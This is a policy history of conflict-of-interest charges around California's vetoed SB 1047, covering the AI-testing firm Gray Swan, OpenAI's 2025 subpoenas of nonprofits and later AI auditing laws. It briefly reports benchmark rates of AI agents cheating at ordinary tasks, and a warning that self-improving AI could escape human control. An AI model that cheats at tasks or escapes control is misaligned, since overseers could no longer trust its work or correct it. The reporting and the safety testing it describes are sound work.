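The general claim that investors and companies lobbied hard has firmer evidence. Ghaffary reported that OpenAI, Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz all had registered lobbyists working on SB 1047. At a conference in December 2024, Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, said that he had been "actually driving the conversation" about the bill (Brice 2024, *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation*, Fortune). Casado had some reason to claim credit for a victory, but the remark also counted against him,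 since he went on to say that investors should not play that role.

Newsom also faced pressure from his own party. Like Pelosi, Silicon Valley members of Congress Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna opposed the bill. Newsom might one day want their help, so he had a political reason to listen to them whether or not any investor called him.

None of these explanations depends on Gray Swan. Lobbyists may have brought up the company in private, and a governor who already disliked the bill might have found the story convenient. But Alexander knew about the charge and was looking for motives that Newsom had not admitted, and he still did not include it among his explanations for the veto.

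### The polls

Both sides used polls to try to show that the public agreed with them. Alexander reports that opponents released a poll whose question he considered badly slanted against the bill. Supporters then arranged what he calls an adversarial collaboration, in which people from both sides agreed on fair wording. In that poll, 62 percent of Californians supported SB 1047 and 25 percent opposed it, with strong support from Democrats, Republicans and technology workers. Astral Codex Ten identifies the people behind the polls only as opponents and supporters.

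A question that both sides helped write is better evidence than one that either side wrote alone. But most people had probably heard little about SB 1047, and their answers depended heavily on the description they had just read. The result is therefore better evidence that Californians liked the idea of such a law than that they had followed the campaign.

The poll also can't measure how much the allegations reduced support for the bill. That would have required asking similar people before and after the Pirate Wires article, or telling half of them about Hendrycks's stake and comparing the answers. The poll does suggest that Newsom was not giving in to public hostility when he vetoed the bill.

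### The sponsors' reputation after the veto

Some critics became friendlier toward the AI safety movement after the veto. Dean Ball, who had repeated the conflict-of-interest charge in August, wrote that the movement was, on the whole, a long-term friend of people who wanted technological progress. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten reproduces, he suggested splitting SB 1047 into smaller pieces that both sides could discuss, starting with audits for the most advanced models. He probably would not have started there if he had seen the audits mainly as a scheme to enrich a testing company.

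Alexander noticed a similar change on the left, where socialists had often dismissed AI safety campaigners as stooges who talked about catastrophe to make technology companies' products sound powerful. He was surprised by how fairly the socialist magazines Jacobin and Current Affairs covered the bill. Jacobin described the dispute as "capitalism versus humanity", with the civil society groups on humanity's side. Alexander thought the campaign had helped by showing that people worried about AI would oppose large companies. If he was right, SB 1047 weakened one of the older suspicions about the sponsors' motives even as the Gray Swan allegation raised a new one.

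### The opponents' financial interests

Supporters of the bill answered the charge by saying that its opponents had far more money at stake. Their main target was Andreessen Horowitz. The firm had invested in OpenAI, which the bill would have regulated, and in many smaller AI companies. Casado conceded to Brice's audience in December, "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias."

Fortune published Fei-Fei Li's essay against SB 1047 without disclosing that Andreessen Horowitz had backed her billion-dollar startup, World Labs. According to an article that Astral Codex Ten quotes, a letter from members of Congress and Pelosi's statement both cited the essay prominently, and neither mentioned the startup or its investor. Pelosi said Li was widely regarded as California's top AI academic.

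Li therefore had influence and a large financial interest, and many readers did not know about the interest. The sums were probably much larger than in Hendrycks's case. If Gray Swan had been worth $20 million, a tenth of it would have been worth $2 million, while a tenth of a billion-dollar company is worth $100 million. (Neither founder's actual share is public, so this only illustrates the difference in scale.)

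How SB 1047 would have affected World Labs is less clear. A new startup might have taken years to train a model expensive enough for the bill to cover. Li could have lost money if the bill had discouraged large companies from releasing free models that World Labs needed, but nobody seems to have shown that World Labs needed them. Hendrycks's company sold something that developers might have bought because of the bill, so his financial link to the law was more direct, though the amount of money was smaller.

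In her essay, Li also argued that the bill's "kill switch", its requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, would devastate open-source AI. Her critics called this false. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had written in June that developers needed to be able to shut down only the models they controlled. Her investment wasn't necessarily the reason for the claim. Many opponents with no stake in World Labs believed much the same thing, and Li may have meant that the bill would make companies afraid to release models at all.

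On the day of the veto, Newsom announced a group of advisers on AI governance and named Li first. She was an obvious choice on scientific grounds, but critics of Hendrycks had objected to someone with a stake in an AI company helping to write the state's rules, and the same objection applied to her.

Conway had some AI investments, but by Alexander's account no more than many other people did. He was important because of his relationship with Newsom, and there is no evidence that the veto made him richer.

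Ng also had an interest in the outcome, because he argued that the bill would hurt startups and was the managing general partner of AI Fund, which invests in them. Like Hendrycks, he could have believed his argument and still stood to gain if his side won.

### Whether both sides' interests got equal coverage

News stories about the bill differed in which interests they mentioned.

| Article (2024) | Supporters' interests mentioned | Opponents' interests mentioned |
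|---|---|---|
| Goldman, 15 July | Hendrycks's post at xAI, CAIS's money from Open Philanthropy, groups funded by Tallinn | Yann LeCun's job at Meta |
| KQED, August | Amazon's backing of Anthropic | Ng's investment fund |
| Ghaffary, 28 August | None | Lobbyists for OpenAI, Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz |

Goldman's article treated the two sides least evenly. She reported who employed and funded Hendrycks, but described Li only as a Stanford professor and Ng only as a founder of Google Brain, an AI research group, without mentioning his fund. KQED mentioned the fund but not who funded CAIS. Ghaffary reported Musk's support for the bill without saying that he owned an AI company.

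Three articles are too few to establish a bias across the press. They give little support to the idea that reporters singled out the sponsors, because only Goldman wrote more about the supporters' interests than about the opponents'. Only writers who had taken a side published detailed accounts. Pirate Wires investigated Hendrycks and the sponsors' donors, while Lovely, in The Nation, investigated Andreessen Horowitz and Li.

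The clearest imbalance was at Fortune. In July it reported the connections of Hendrycks, a leading supporter of the bill, but in August it ran Li's argument against the bill without mentioning her startup's investor. Different editors may well have handled the two pieces, and opinion pages often rely on contributors to declare their own interests. Still, a reader who followed the bill only in Fortune would have taken Li, one of its leading critics, for a disinterested professor.

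## Gray Swan and AI auditing without SB 1047, October 2024 to December 2026

Because of the veto, no developer had to test a model or hire an auditor under SB 1047. The next two years are therefore a rough test of the critics' claim in July 2024 that Gray Swan stood to gain from the bill, and of the company's claim that month that its business model did not depend on it.

### Growth without the bill

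Gray Swan raised $40 million in May 2026 in a Series A, usually a startup's first large round of venture capital. Link (2026), in *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*, the company's own announcement, named Wing Venture Capital and Madrona as the lead investors. Gray Swan said it had more than 20 customers and named Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of its platform. It also said that 11 recent system cards, the safety reports that developers issue with new models, cited its work. (That is 11 documents, which need not mean 11 developers.)

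The company still sold Shade, its automated attack tool. It had added Cygnal, which blocks dangerous behaviour by models in use, and Arena, a series of public competitions to break models. Arena had more than 15,000 participants in May and, according to Gray Swan's website, more than 23,000 later in the year.

Gray Swan also publishes test results. By December 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* had reports on 78 models and used 17 benchmarks. Two of these measure how often an attacker can get a model to help with chemical or biological weapons. On the biological test, a single attack on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had about a 2.9 percent chance of succeeding. SB 1047 would have required developers to assess much the same dangers. By 2026, Gray Swan was clearly able to do this work for the largest developers, which had been only a guess in 2024.

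The company's growth also suggests how much Hendrycks gave up. Gray Swan did not announce a valuation, but if the new investors bought a fifth of the company, it would have been worth $200 million. The new shares would have diluted a 10 percent stake from July 2024 to 8 percent, worth $16 million. A 0.5 percent stake would have been worth $800,000 after the same dilution. Earlier investors would have reduced both figures somewhat. Hendrycks could have made that money without SB 1047, though he could not have known that in 2024.

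### How much the law might have added

Gray Swan's growth shows that the company did not need SB 1047. It is much weaker evidence against the critics' claim that the bill would bring in extra business, because nobody can observe the sales Gray Swan would have made if Newsom had signed.

How much the bill would have increased demand for outside testing depends on how much developers would have bought without it. The company's announcement named only three of the largest developers as users. Google and xAI may be among its unnamed customers, or they may be companies that would have bought testing only if the law required it.

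Other laws also complicate the comparison. Wiener's next AI safety bill, SB 53, became law in 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to report with each new model the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a September staff analysis. A developer that reports no outside evaluation might look careless, which gives it a reason to hire an evaluator.

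The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI were all publishing fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Gray Swan used "global regulatory frameworks tightening" as a selling point in its funding announcement. The company grew without SB 1047, but some of its customers probably had other laws in mind.

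### The promise not to become an auditor

Gray Swan seems to have kept its July 2024 promise not to become a compliance auditor. It advertises testing, red teaming, protection and safety training for models, none of which involves checking whether a developer obeyed the law.

Gray Swan comes close to the subject of auditing in one place, a sales page for model developers titled *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*. There the company offers outside evaluation with documentation "that satisfies regulators and auditors", which is evidence that someone else's audit could rely on.

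Brandon Gorrell had predicted in Pirate Wires that auditors would need data from a tool like Shade. He was right about the kind of business Gray Swan would seek, but the company found that business without a California audit requirement in force. This did not break the company's promise, which did not cover testing.

### Testers whom developers choose and pay

When testing is voluntary, the developer chooses and pays the tester, decides how much access to give, and writes the system card that reports the results. If two firms are equally competent but one often finds serious problems a week before launch, a developer in a hurry has an obvious reason to hire the other. Both firms know this, so even an honest tester has some reason to phrase a bad result gently.

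The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in December 2025, described outside reviews of AI companies as "far from independent". The institute supported SB 1047 and is not neutral about voluntary oversight, but its judgement fits the incentives.

Testers also face pressure to be strict. Developers pay for outside tests partly so that other people will believe the results, and people won't believe a tester known for leniency. Businesses that buy security testing usually want to find flaws before criminals do.

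Gray Swan also has an incentive to exaggerate the weaknesses it finds, because it sells remedies as well as tests. Its sales page offers training that makes a model's safeguards harder to remove, and customers have more reason to buy Cygnal if they have just learned that a chatbot is easy to break.

Readers of a system card can allow for these incentives only if they know the terms on which the tester worked. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 53* (2025), describes an earlier version of the bill that would have required developers to disclose how much access an outside tester had before release, whether the tester was independent, and what limits the developer put on the assessment or on the tester's freedom to talk about it. By September the bill required only a summary of the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

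Anthropic, one of Gray Swan's customers, proposed a stronger remedy in June 2026. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a July analysis of a different bill, quotes Anthropic's plan for compulsory evaluation. Evaluators would have no financial interest in the developer and could publish their concerns freely. Anthropic also suggested paying evaluators with government money or from a pooled fund, so that they would not depend on any one developer. If developers paid into a common fund and someone else assigned the evaluators, no developer could punish a harsh report by hiring a different evaluator.

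Gray Swan's safeguards for its tracker include a published independence policy and change log, and a way to report errors. The company also says it publishes every result, which matters because a developer can leave an embarrassing finding out of its own system card.

Gray Swan writes the tests and keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them. This is sensible, but it makes the scores harder for outsiders to check. The log for 2 December 2026 lists results for a Nemotron model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", the name of one of the company's first products. The label suggests that Gray Swan is scoring its own work alongside other companies'.

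### Zico Kolter's seat on OpenAI's board

On 8 August 2024, two weeks after Gray Swan announced Hendrycks's divestment, OpenAI appointed Zico Kolter, another Gray Swan co-founder, to its board of directors (OpenAI, 2024). He also joined the board's Safety and Security Committee, which makes recommendations on critical safety decisions for all OpenAI projects, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon’s Kolter Joins OpenAI Board of Directors, Safety and Security Committee*. He later became its chair. Datadog's conference biography *Zico Kolter* lists that post alongside his role at Gray Swan, where he was chief scientist in 2026.

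Kolter therefore helped oversee safety at a company that used the services of Gray Swan, which he had co-founded. As a director, he could favour Gray Swan over a rival tester. Gray Swan's staff might also hesitate to publish a damaging result about a company whose board includes their chief scientist.

There is no evidence that either has happened. OpenAI's newest models score well on the tracker. On a test of whether agents cheat at ordinary tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, compared with 8 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, and the simplest explanation is that Astra cheats less. The Arena results also suggest that OpenAI's models are hard to break. In a competition that November with 4,508 participants, an OpenAI model was the hardest of 24 to break. Gray Swan says it tests the models anonymously in these competitions, and it would be harder for the company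 to bias the results of attacks by thousands of outsiders than those of a test run by its own staff.

The usual remedy would be for Kolter to recuse himself from OpenAI's decisions about hiring Gray Swan and from Gray Swan's work on OpenAI's models. It is unclear whether he does either.

Unlike Hendrycks in July 2024, Kolter was not advising legislators, and both of his roles were public, so anyone reading Gray Swan's results for an OpenAI model can find out about the connection. But Hendrycks gave up his financial interest within days of the criticism, whereas disclosing Kolter's connection does not remove it.

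The appointment also slightly weakens the theory that Gray Swan was counting on SB 1047. Kolter, one of the startup's founders, joined OpenAI's board before the final votes, and OpenAI opposed the bill that summer. But one director doesn't decide a company's lobbying, and Kolter's own view of the bill is not known.

### Compulsory audits after the veto

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's Assembly committee, which had made audits compulsory in SB 1047, tried again in July 2025 with amendments to SB 53 that would have required yearly outside audits of whether large developers followed their own safety protocols. The audits would have begun in 2030, to give what the committee's analysis called "the nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow.

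The committee said the amendment implemented a recommendation from the working group Newsom had convened after his veto. The CAIS Action Fund did not sponsor SB 53, and Hendrycks had given up his Gray Swan stake a year earlier, so the clause's return is hard to attribute to either.

By September, less than two months after the clause was added, legislators had removed it "to address opposition concerns". They also made other concessions, such as cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

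By July 2026, no bill requiring independent audits of AI had become law in California. The committee's analysis of SB 813 that month lists other bills with audit clauses, covering health-care software, chatbots for children and automated decisions about people. Amendments removed the clause from several, Newsom vetoed one, and others were still pending.

The committee thought the main obstacle was the lack of agreed rules about who could do an audit and how. It relied on a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent" and asked for certified, accountable professionals. The committee's reading is rather generous to these groups, because they wrote the letter to oppose AB 1405, a bill that would have regulated auditors. They could fairly have replied that the bill had too little detail, since at the time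 it would have required auditors to follow "generally accepted industry best practices", and few existed.

Illinois went further in 2026, when its legislature passed SB 315, which requires yearly compliance audits of developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Anthropic supported the bill, as did OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047. By July the governor had signalled that he would sign it. The audits closely resemble those in SB 1047, but the Illinois bill also requires the audit report to list any conflicts of interest among the people who did the audit, which SB 1047's audit clause did not.

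### California's register and voluntary verifiers

Newsom signed two bills about AI auditors on 9 September 2026. Neither requires any company to have an audit.

Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. From 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without being on it, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An auditor may not seek a job with a company it is auditing, or conduct an audit if it has a financial, business or other relationship that "would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence.

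The employment rule is weaker than the one Bauer-Kahan first proposed. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) describes a version that barred auditors from working for a company within a year before or after auditing it. The rule on relationships, however, is broader than the original ban on financial interests. It would probably stop a firm from auditing a developer that was also a major customer for its testing tools, which SB 1047 had not expressly prevented. It would probably also stop Gray Swan from auditing OpenAI while Kolter held both posts.

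State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 lets the state designate "independent verification organizations", meaning auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text. The Government Operations Agency, which SB 1047 would have told to write rules for audits by 2027, now has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for designation. It must consider whether an organisation:

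- manages conflicts of interest that might undermine its work;
- has no operational or management dependence on the company it assesses;
- is free from that company's control in reaching its conclusions.

A verifier may take payment from the company at market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. Each year, it must also report any funding changes that bear on its independence. These rules address the most direct conflict of interest, payment for a favorable result, but they don't stop a developer from choosing a more lenient verifier the following year.

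| Bill | Audit provision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Yearly audits from 2026 | Vetoed |
| SB 53 (2025) | Yearly audits from 2030 | Enacted without the audits |
| AB 1405 (2026) | Register of auditors from 2029, with no duty to be audited | Enacted |
| SB 813 (2026) | Designated verifiers, with no duty to use one | Enacted |

SB 813 defines a covered audit as a check on the controls and systems a company needs to comply with state law. Most of Gray Swan's work for system cards probably falls outside that definition. If so, the new independence rules will apply to voluntary audits but leave the tests that developers buy unregulated.

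Gray Swan could still apply to become a verifier, since its expertise is close to what the law describes. Doing so might not break its 2024 promise, because the law lets verifiers register without conducting compliance audits. The company was not among the bill's registered supporters or opponents in July 2026.

The two laws may lead to compulsory audits. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that they were a first step, and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". By the time audits became compulsory, a register and a set of standards would already exist, which would remove the business groups' main stated objection.

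### Fathom's interest in SB 813

SB 813's only sponsor was a nonprofit called Fathom, whose position raised a question much like the one about Hendrycks. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the original version of the bill would have had the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models. Courts would have presumed that a developer with a certificate had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise, which would have given developers good reason to pay for certification.

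The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813*, a staff analysis from April 2025, described Fathom, the bill's sponsor, as "an entity with hopes of becoming an MRO", the bill's term for one of these certifiers. Fathom thus hoped to fill a role that its own bill would create. That is a more direct link than anyone established between SB 1047 and Gray Swan, which did not sponsor SB 1047 and whose products that bill never mentioned.

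Money was less of a concern with Fathom, a charity with no shareholders who could profit from certificates. Fathom says in its *Open Letter* that philanthropists fund it and that it takes no corporate donations. It could still have gained fees, staff and a good deal of influence over which models counted as safe, and an organisation may want those things as much as an owner wants profits.

Legislators also knew about Fathom's hopes early, because committee staff described them in the first pages of the analysis. The remark does not seem to have led to a press campaign like the one against Hendrycks. Reporters had no hidden stake to uncover, and SB 813 was much less famous than SB 1047.

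The bill stalled in 2025. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's co-founder, told Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) that a revised version would change the legal protection for companies that took part. The enacted law drops the presumption and allows a court to treat an audit as relevant to a case but not conclusive. This made certification less valuable, which weakened any charge of self-interest against Fathom. It is unclear whether Fathom still hopes to become a verifier.

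## Charges against the same sponsors, 2025 and 2026

Two of SB 1047's three sponsors worked with Senator Scott Wiener again in 2025, on SB 53. *What They Are Saying*, a September 2025 press release from Wiener's office, lists the new bill's sponsors as Encode (formerly Encode Justice), Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project, another AI policy group. The CAIS Action Fund, the third sponsor of SB 1047, was not listed. Nobody seems to have publicly explained why, so its absence is not evidence that the Gray Swan charge had made it unwelcome.

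Nathan Calvin worked on both bills. He was still speaking for the Action Fund at the end of August 2024, but joined Encode later that year and became its general counsel.

### Legislators and the sponsors in 2025

According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, by mid-July 2025 SB 53 had passed the Senate 37–0 and the Assembly Judiciary Committee 12–0. The Judiciary Committee had backed SB 1047 9–1 a year earlier, at the hearing where Hendrycks testified. Those votes show no sign that the 2024 allegations damaged Encode or Economic Security California Action in Sacramento.

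The comparison makes the sponsors look somewhat better than it should, because SB 53 required much less of developers. The largest had to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, but the bill set no standard for doing so. The Senate also voted before Wiener amended the bill in July.

SB 53 was also harder to portray as something the sponsors had devised for their own benefit, because it drew on the recommendations of Newsom's working group. Fei-Fei Li, a leading opponent of SB 1047, helped lead that group, which had favored much the same approach as the bill.

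Wiener's press release quoted the chief executive of Omidyar Network praising SB 53 but did not mention that Omidyar Network had given Encode its first funding. The omission is minor, since a philanthropic funder would not have profited from the bill, but some readers probably took the praise as independent.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI made the most serious charge of 2025 as part of its legal fight with Musk, who had sued to stop the company from restructuring as a for-profit business. In December 2024, Encode (2024) announced that it had filed an amicus brief, an argument from a non-party to the case, urging the court to block the restructuring. In its *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2024), Encode cited its work on SB 1047 among its qualifications.

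In August 2025 OpenAI served one subpoena on Encode and another on Calvin personally. A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner, according to Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later published the nine requests for documents, which Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #15*, reproduces. They included:

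- any part Musk had played in founding Encode, and any money he had given it directly or indirectly;
- any coordination over OpenAI with Musk, Meta, Mark Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute;
- the names of all Encode's funders, with amounts and dates;
- all documents about OpenAI's governance and possible changes to it;
- all documents about SB 53 or its potential effect on OpenAI.

OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary described this to the San Francisco Standard as a search for conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. Kwon wrote that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding. He wanted to know whether it was working with "third parties who have a commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI".

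That is a reasonable question about a group that lobbies on AI, and critics had asked much the same about CAIS's donors in 2024. But a list of funders would have answered most of it. The request about SB 53 would also have shown OpenAI whom Encode had talked to about the bill, which OpenAI was trying to change. Calvin said these people included legislators and former OpenAI employees.

Kwon denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 and said it had only commented on how to harmonise the bill with other standards. But in a letter to Newsom's office, the company had asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined a framework such as the EU's code of practice. Calvin argued that this could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from the bill's main requirements.

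### Encode's answer

Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode, that Encode had never spoken to him, and that the documents OpenAI wanted about him did not exist. Encode refused to hand over its private communications, and according to Calvin, OpenAI never replied to its objection. Kwon gave a compatible account, saying that Calvin's lawyers had denied having some of the material and refused to provide the rest. The period for gathering evidence had closed by October, with most of OpenAI's questions unanswered.

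No public evidence shows that Musk paid for Encode's work or had any part in SB 53. Because Encode did not answer every request, the subpoenas did not rule out other funders with a stake in OpenAI's competitors.

Outside lawyers doubted that the requests were proper. In *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025), James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, said it was "really hard" to see how whether Musk had funded the nonprofits was relevant to the lawsuit. A judge had allowed OpenAI to gather evidence about Musk's attempt to buy the company, but said in August that the court was reconsidering after seeing how much OpenAI was asking for. Kwon replied that lawyers normally start with broad requests and then negotiate. That could explain why OpenAI asked for "all" documents, but not why its requests included SB 53.

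Encode was one of several nonprofits that received subpoenas, and at least seven said publicly that they had. Michael Page, a former litigator and OpenAI employee who had worked with several of them, pointed out that some had filed nothing in Musk's case. He said what they had in common was campaigning against OpenAI's restructuring. One of them, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, reportedly had to answer a request for all its documents on SB 1047, a year after the veto. The seven that Field identifies do not include the CAIS Action Fund or Economic Security California Action.

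The subpoenas burdened small organisations even though they turned up no known link to Musk. Encode had three full-time employees and found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Tyler Johnston, the only employee of the watchdog the Midas Project, said every insurer he approached for legal cover turned him down. Calvin waited until Newsom had signed SB 53 to give his full account, because he did not want the bill to become a story about Encode fighting OpenAI.

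OpenAI's reputation also suffered. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote on X that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his career by speaking up.

The charge about Gray Swan had a much firmer basis than OpenAI's, because no one disputed that Hendrycks owned a stake in Gray Swan. OpenAI began with a suspicion about Musk and has published nothing that confirms it.

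### Encode's known donors

Encode had a documented link to Jaan Tallinn, an investor in OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, rather than to Musk. Encode's *Donate* page lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its funders, and the fund's late-2024 grant to Encode came from Tallinn. That fits Kwon's description of a commercial interest adverse to OpenAI, but the grant was modest, and there is no sign that Tallinn asked for anything concerning OpenAI in return.

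Encode also lists the Future of Life Institute, to which Musk had donated millions. This is the closest thing to a link between Encode and Musk, but the institute has had other donors, and nobody has shown that his money went to Encode.

Page argued that OpenAI could have learned who funded Encode's brief from the funding information in the brief itself. Kwon still had a point about Encode's wider funding, because its donations page lists foundations without the amounts or dates of their donations.

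Encode says it has a strict policy against taking money from "corporations, foreign governments, or executives at frontier AI companies". It does accept donations from those companies' ordinary employees. It is unclear when Encode adopted the policy, so it may not have been a response to the 2024 allegations or to OpenAI.

The policy has gaps. An investor in an AI company can still donate if he is not one of its executives, as Tallinn's grant illustrates. An ordinary employee may own shares worth millions of dollars, whose value a new law could change. The policy also covers only Encode's income, not what its staff own, so it would not have prevented a case like Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan. To prevent such a case, a rule would have to require staff to declare investments in companies that their proposals might affect, and preferably to tell legislators about them.

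Neither CAIS nor Economic Security California Action is known to have published a rule of that kind since 2024.

### Hendrycks's later advisory posts

When Hendrycks joined Scale AI as an adviser in November 2024, he told Goldman that he and the company had been "collaborating on research" and evaluating models over the previous year, a period that included the whole SB 1047 campaign.

Scale AI, like Gray Swan, could have sold testing services to developers under a law like SB 1047. It was also a far larger company, valued at about $14 billion, so even a 0.1 percent stake would have been worth about $14 million. But this time Hendrycks stated his terms when the appointment became public, and he held no shares.

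He was also still xAI's safety adviser in April 2025, on the same terms, according to his biography for a Singapore conference. In November 2026 he announced that he no longer advised AI companies. Ending that work removed the divided loyalties that had remained even though he took only a token salary.

By then, critics had largely stopped talking about Gray Swan. Goldman recalled the charge when Hendrycks joined Scale AI, but her 2025 article about Encode did not mention it, and neither did any of OpenAI's nine requests. This was partly because Encode had never had any connection to Gray Swan. OpenAI was looking for ways to question the motives of people who had worked on SB 1047, and it asked about donors instead.

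### CAIS and Anthropic

In 2024, critics suggested that CAIS's donors stood to gain from SB 1047 through their shares in Anthropic. On 18 November 2026, just before Anthropic's shares began trading on the stock market, CAIS publicly attacked the company.

*The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, and calls on people to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reported that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had organised the statement. CAIS's own *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) described a smaller role, saying that CAIS had joined a coalition in signing it.

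A group trying to raise the value of its donors' Anthropic shares would hardly have told investors, just before the listing, that the company was unsafe. The warning is strong evidence that Anthropic's investors did not control CAIS in 2026, but weaker evidence about 2024, because a charity's donors and opinions can change in two years. Open Philanthropy, for example, had made its exit grant to CAIS in 2023.

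In the statement, CAIS also accuses Anthropic of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation". David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture in October 2025, though he did not direct the charge at the sponsors of SB 53. Opponents of SB 1047 had made the same charge against CAIS and its donors, and CAIS was now making a version of it against Anthropic. According to Constantin, CAIS also accused the company of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. CAIS's two accusations are consistent only if the regulation that served Anthropic was fairly weak.

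Hendrycks also said that some AI safety groups were afraid of losing funding if they criticised Anthropic. Critics had said something similar about his own organisation and its donors in 2024. But such fear does not show that any donor threatened to withdraw a grant.

Some signatories had commercial interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin, who helped recruit Hendrycks to xAI in 2023, now runs another AI company, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. Both might benefit if Anthropic lost customers or political influence. The statement's website lists their affiliations.

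The list of signatories also suggests that the 2024 allegations about Hendrycks's past stake in a testing company did not make people avoid him. It included Nobel laureates, open-source advocates and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Many open-source advocates and members of Verdon's movement had opposed SB 1047. Those who signed may have done so because they distrusted Anthropic more than they trusted CAIS.
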